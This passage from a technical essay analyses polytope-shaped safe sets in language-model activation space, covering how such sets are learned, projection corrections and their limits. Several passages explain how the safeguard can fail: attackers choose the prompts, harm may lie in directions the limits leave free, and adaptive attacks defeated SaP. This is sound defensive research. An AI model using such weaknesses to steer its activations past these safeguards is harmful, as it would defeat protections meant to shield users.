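Finding the polytope is harder than collecting the examples. Gottlieb and colleagues choose one half-space at a time, each containing all the safe examples and excluding as many of the remaining unsafe ones as possible. If t half-spaces are enough, at least one excludes 1/t or more of the remaining unsafe examples, so the number left falls geometrically. But a search guaranteed to find a good half-space takes on the order of m^(c/γ²) steps for m examples, again apart from a logarithm in the exponent, which is infeasible for γ = 0.1. A simpler version that tries random directions did fairly well on artificial data with up to 20 dimensions, using at worst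 about three times as many half-spaces as necessary.

Patel and Vempala (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin*, reduced the running time for small margins. Their algorithm draws a few unsafe examples, which may all be excluded by one true facet. It then picks a random half-space that excludes them and contains a large sample of safe examples. It repeats this process many times. The running time grows roughly as 2^√d, which for d = 4,096 is 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, even without the constants and logarithms. Known lower bounds rule out a much faster method within a broad class of algorithms. SaP and similar methods use gradient descent, which is fast but may not find the polytope.

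A designer can check some of the assumptions behind the margin bound on a language model, but not the most important one.

| Assumption | Can a designer check it? |
|---|---|
| All activations lie in a ball of known radius | Yes, for the examples. One very long activation makes the relative margin small for all of them. |
| A polytope with few facets separates the examples by a margin | Yes, by finding one. Failing to find one proves little. |
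| The examples are independent | Yes, from how they were collected. Activations from the same answer are not. |
| New activations come from the same distribution as the examples | No, because an attacker chooses the prompts. |

Perfect separation seems unlikely in practice. On new examples, Chen and colleagues' polytopes were 91.2% accurate for Llama2-7B, 90.8% for Ministral-8B and 84.0% for Qwen2-1.5B. Patel and Vempala relax the assumption by allowing a share η of the examples to be unsafe but within the margin, which raises the error bound to η + ε.

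Even when every assumption holds, the bound only limits the share of examples that the polytope misclassifies. Projection puts a corrected activation exactly on the polytope's boundary, where the margin assumption implies there are no examples. The designer therefore can't infer from a low error rate how the model will behave after a correction. Tightening every limit by γ after training would at least move corrected activations to the inner edge of the margin, next to the safe examples.

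### Which nearest point?

The boundary point that an activation is projected to depends on how distance is measured. If activations vary much more in some directions than in others, the nearest point by Euclidean distance may be a combination of values that the network rarely produces.

Suppose activations have two independent coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviations of 10 and 1. The limit is x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6, and a prompt produces (12, 0). A covariance-weighted distance, which is the earlier weighted distance with M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix, measures each change relative to how much activations usually vary in that direction. Projecting with this distance moves the activation along Σa = (100, 1) instead of a = (1, 1).

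| | Activation | Distance from the mean in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | (12, 0) | 1.2 |
| Euclidean projection | (9, −3) | 3.1 |
| Covariance-weighted projection | (6.06, −0.06) | 0.6 |

Both corrected activations satisfy the limit. The Euclidean correction moves the activation a shorter distance, but it gives the second coordinate a value three standard deviations below its mean. If activations follow a normal distribution, fewer than 1 in 100 are that unusual, so the later layers may have had little training on anything similar.

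If the mean activation lies in C, the weighted projection can't make an activation more unusual by this measure. The projection leaves the mean unchanged and never increases the weighted distance between two points, so the projected activation is at most as far from the mean as the original was.

But a typical activation may still be unacceptable. Suppose the first coordinate represents the topic of the conversation and the second represents hostility, and the limit mixes them because the probe was imperfect. The weighted projection then halves the topic coordinate and leaves hostility almost unchanged, while the Euclidean projection reduces both equally. A designer would have to compare the generated texts to see which correction is better.

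The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. For 4,096 coordinates it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer than 4,097 examples the estimate has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to each diagonal entry. As the constant grows, the projection based on this matrix approaches the Euclidean projection, so the designer has to choose a constant that gives an acceptable compromise between the covariance-based and Euclidean projections.

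### Does safety need only a few directions?

A defender of convex safe sets can reply that safety may depend on only a few combinations of the activation's thousands of coordinates. Suppose the safe region is a disc of radius 1 in two directions and has no limit in the other 4,094. A 23-sided polygon can enclose the disc while extending at most 1% beyond it. The same 23 linear constraints then approximate the region in all 4,096 dimensions, and projection changes the activation only in the two relevant directions. The exponential counts would then depend on the number of relevant directions rather than on d.

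Having more dimensions may even make flat limits more suitable. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish prompts about positive and negative emotions. The probes were clearly more accurate for models with more than 2,000 coordinates per activation than for smaller ones, including on emotions the probes had not been trained on. However, the larger models were probably also more capable in other ways. Teo and colleagues argue that the same linear structure makes larger models more vulnerable to edits that weaken their safeguards.

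The success of two facets per harm category is the most direct evidence for the reply, but it doesn't show that only two directions matter. Each of Uehara and colleagues' facets is flat in the autoencoder's feature space and can combine any number of features, so a single facet can depend on many directions of the original activation.

Uehara and colleagues also tested only in English, on the same kinds of harm as in the training data. A few facets were enough to separate those examples, but other harmful activations may lie in directions along which the examples hardly differ. They leave new kinds of harm to future work.

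A small number of linear limits leaves most directions free. With 30 limits on 4,096 coordinates, at least 4,066 mutually perpendicular directions remain in which an activation can move any distance without breaking a limit. This is harmless if those directions carry only topic, style and grammar. But if one of them represents a kind of harm that the examples didn't include, the projection never corrects movement in that direction.

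Random tests are unlikely to find such a direction. By the bound on caps, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has at most about a 1 in 780 million chance of having a component of at least 0.1 along any given direction. A tester who pushes activations in random directions will therefore almost always move them nearly perpendicular to the harmful direction. An attacker who can see how the output changes can adjust each attempt and move towards harm much faster.

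The earlier results for SaP are consistent with both sides of the argument. Its success against unfamiliar harmful requests on two of three models suggests that the learned directions weren't specific to the training examples. But the adaptive attacks it failed to stop may have used directions that the limits left free, although SaP's approximate correction step could also explain the failure. Training SaP without one category of harm, then testing it on that category, would measure more directly how much the known directions reveal about the unknown ones.
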